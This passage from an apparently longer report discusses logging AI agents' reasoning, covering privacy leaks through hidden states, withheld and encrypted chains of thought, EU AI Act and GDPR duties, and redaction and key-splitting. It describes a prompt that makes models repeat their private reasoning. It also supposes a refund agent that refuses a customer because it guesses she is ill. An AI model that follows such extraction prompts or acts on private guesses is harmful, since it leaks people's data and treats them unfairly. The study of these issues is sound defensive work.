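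Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, tested this kind of leak with hospital notes. Just before a model summarised each note, they recorded its hidden state at the last token of the prompt and the average of its hidden states over all the prompt's tokens. They trained probes to predict the patient's recorded race from each vector, though the prompt did not include race as a separate field. Special training brought the probes' accuracy on the last-token state close to chance (20%), but race remained substantially easier to predict from the average. An operator therefore has to test the exact vectors it stores, because removing information from one may leave it in another.

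A user's wording often reveals such attributes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social status from hidden states, with published scores of 0.94 to 0.98. A simple classifier that used only the wording of the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. The probes may therefore have learned little beyond the wording, which makes them weaker evidence of how the model represents a user. A stored score that correctly gives someone's age is still personal data, whether it was derived from the hidden states or the wording.

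Adding random noise before storage is not an easy solution. Bell tried 1,536 settings, looking for one that kept the model's top prediction the same at least half the time and let an attacker who knew the type of noise pick out the right text at most half the time. None did both. One type of noise was strong enough to defeat the attackers in every model and layer tested, but at that strength it also changed the model's top prediction more than half the time. A probe might still work with noise that changes the model's predictions, so an operator could test noise on its own probes.

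### Reasoning that customers never receive

Only someone with access to the reasoning can make these choices. OpenAI has withheld raw chains of thought from ordinary users since it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, citing user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. It wanted to avoid training the model on what is acceptable to say in its reasoning, so that monitors could learn from it, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text.

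Developers have a competitive reason to keep reasoning text private, because other developers can train models on it, much as DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited how much of the Hugging Face agents' reasoning outsiders could quote.

Some providers give customers an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning. In its 2025 documentation for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic says that customers receive a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version of the full text. The customer's software returns the encrypted text with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so the model can continue. OpenAI also offers encrypted reasoning, for customers that do not want the company to store their data.

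An operator should keep these sealed copies even though it cannot read them, because the provider could decrypt them for an auditor after an incident, if it still has the key and agrees to use it. In the meantime, the operator cannot replay the run or train a probe on the reasoning. An operator that needs to do its own audits is better off with a model it can run itself, like gpt-oss-120b in the sample record, at least for its riskiest work.

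Withholding the reasoning text does not fully protect it either. Green and colleagues added a short instruction asking models to repeat their reasoning. In an average of 24.7% of cases, this revealed at least one more private detail than an attack on the system prompt did.

### What the law requires companies to log

The EU AI Act's three articles on logs apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing.

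| Article | Who it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developers of the system | Build it so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

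An agent that screened job applicants would be in the high-risk class, but the refund agent and a coding agent that edits billing software normally would not.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Sharif gives in the draft log format. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Operators should therefore check the current text of the Act for their deadline rather than rely on a log format's summary.

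The Act does not specify whether "events" include reasoning text. Article 12 requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. It lists minimum contents only for systems that use faces or other biometrics to recognise people at a distance: the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. None of these describes the system's reasoning, so a log of inputs, tool calls and results probably satisfies the Act.

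A regulator could argue for a broader reading. If a hiring agent rejected an applicant because it guessed that she was pregnant, the only sign of that risk might be in its reasoning, and the regulator could say that the guess is an event relevant to identifying risks. Even then, a deployer that receives only summaries of the agent's reasoning from its provider could reply that the full reasoning was never under its control.

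American state laws leave a similar gap. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents, but the laws do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence the developers must keep. A developer could delete the agents' chains of thought and still report an incident on time.

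### Deletion requests and court orders

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies collect and keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and requires them to delete it when that purpose ends. Companies can still keep logs for audits, but the chance that a log might be useful one day is a weak reason to keep it. People can also ask a company to erase their data, but the company may refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. A customer therefore usually could not have a log erased if Article 19 or 26 of the EU AI Act requires the company to keep it.

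Erasure conflicts with the hash chains that protect a log from tampering. If each hash covers the content of an entry, erasing the content makes that entry impossible to verify. Sharif's format replaces a deleted entry with a marker, called a tombstone, that preserves the chain. One way to do this is to store a separate hash of the content and build the chain from that:

h(n) = SHA-256(h(n−1), n, SHA-256(c(n))).

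The company can then erase the content c(n) and keep only its hash. This works well for long texts, but short content is easy to guess from its hash. A century has about 36,500 dates, so a computer could hash every possible date of birth in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The logging software should therefore add a long random number to the content before hashing it, and erase that number together with the content.

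A court can order a company to keep records it has promised to delete. In May 2025, the judge handling evidence in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had told users it would normally remove deleted chats within 30 days. The order affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved. In November the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

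That dispute was about ChatGPT's answers to its users. A company that stores its agents' reasoning also creates records that the other side in a lawsuit could request, including guesses and accusations that the agents left out of their answers. A short retention period protects people only until somebody sues, because a court can then order the company to stop deleting its logs. Such an order doesn't expose data that the company never stored.

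### How much to keep

Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". They open with the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents involving Anthropic's and Google's models.

This matters in ordinary cases too, such as the refund. If the agent refused because the deadline had passed, it applied the company's policy, but if it refused because it thought the customer was ill or dishonest, the company may have treated her unlawfully. The reply is the same in both cases, and without the reasoning nobody may think to ask why the agent refused. Deletion can also suit the company, because an operator that is free to decide what it no longer needs can discard evidence of its own mistakes and describe this as respect for privacy.

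The argument for keeping less is that records are rarely needed. An operator might store a million runs and audit a hundred. The customers in the other 999,900 runs would risk having their records leaked, read by a curious employee or disclosed under a court order, and would get little in return. Keeping an agent's false suspicion of fraud on file can also do harm, because another agent may later read it as fact. In one of Otroshi Shahreza's tests, a model's earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation after the underlying record had been removed, and the model repeated part of that record in 8 of 57 cases.

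Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different runs. A full record is easy to justify for an agent that can refuse someone a job or change billing code, but not for one that suggests recipes. Operators of the first kind of agent still need a way to keep the record without exposing everyone in it.

### Four compromises and one refund request

Suppose the refund customer asks for her record four months after the refusal. The GDPR gives her a right to a copy of her personal data, which probably includes the agent's guess about her health. It does not entitle her to her neighbour's data, and the company may also want to protect its fraud rules.

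**Redaction before storage.** Software could remove personal data before storing the record. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares several filters, from simple rules to large language models, and finds that none is best for every model and that some do badly on particular styles of reasoning. A filter that looks for names and numbers would miss an inference such as "she is probably having treatment". Otroshi Shahreza found that some models also reveal private information by refusing to answer. When asked whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of those who had one and 25% of those who did not, so a refusal made a diagnosis more likely.

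Even a filter that works may delete the reason for the decision. With the illness and the neighbour removed, the record would show only that the agent considered some information and refused. Redaction also prevents an exact replay, and it has to cover everything in the record, because removing the text achieves nothing if the token IDs or hidden states remain.

Redacting while the agent is still working is worse, because it can change the agent's decisions. Green and colleagues replaced personal details in a model's reasoning before it wrote its answer. The answers became 3 percentage points more private on average, but the model shared appropriate information 8 points less often.

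**Split keys.** The company could store the full record in encrypted form and divide the key among three holders, such as itself, an outside auditor and a customer body, so that any two can open it. A simple method hides the key K in the equation of a straight line:

f(x) = K + ax.

If K is 5 and the random slope a is 3, the holders receive f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14. Any two of these points fix the line and therefore K, but one point fits a line through any K. (Real systems do this with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which they wrap around, so that one share reveals nothing.)

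Splitting the key protects the record from a single dishonest employee or a stolen disk, and it stops the company from quietly reading the record for other purposes. If each run has its own key, the holders can also erase a run by destroying enough shares of that key, even if encrypted copies survive in backups. But splitting the key only controls who can open the record. After two holders open the refund run, somebody still has to remove the neighbour's data before the customer sees it.

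**Short retention.** If the company deleted its records after 30 days, the customer would get nothing, and an auditor of the billing run would also be too late, because that error came to light after three months. Keeping records for six months would cover both cases. The company could keep records longer when someone complains, but that helps only people who realise in time that something went wrong. The refund customer received a plausible reply and had no obvious reason to complain.

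An independent investigator could read the whole run and answer a person's question about it without giving them the text. Ezell and colleagues recommend this kind of access for incidents. A February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about automated credit scoring, also supports it. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of how a system used their data. If the company says that this would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

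This suits the refund request best. The investigator could report that the agent had guessed at an illness and compared her with another customer, without naming the neighbour or revealing the fraud rules. With access to the model, the investigator could also rerun the case repeatedly without the mention of a hospital and count how often the agent refuses. But the customer has to trust someone else's reading, as outsiders did with the Hugging Face transcripts, and the process is too expensive to repeat for every small refund.

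The compromises work better together. For an agent that makes decisions about people, a company could encrypt the complete record, split the key, delete ordinary runs after six months and keep disputed ones until the dispute ends. It could then give the person who asks a redacted copy and let an investigator compare that copy with the original. The redaction would still remove details, but the investigator could check whether it had removed the reason for the decision.
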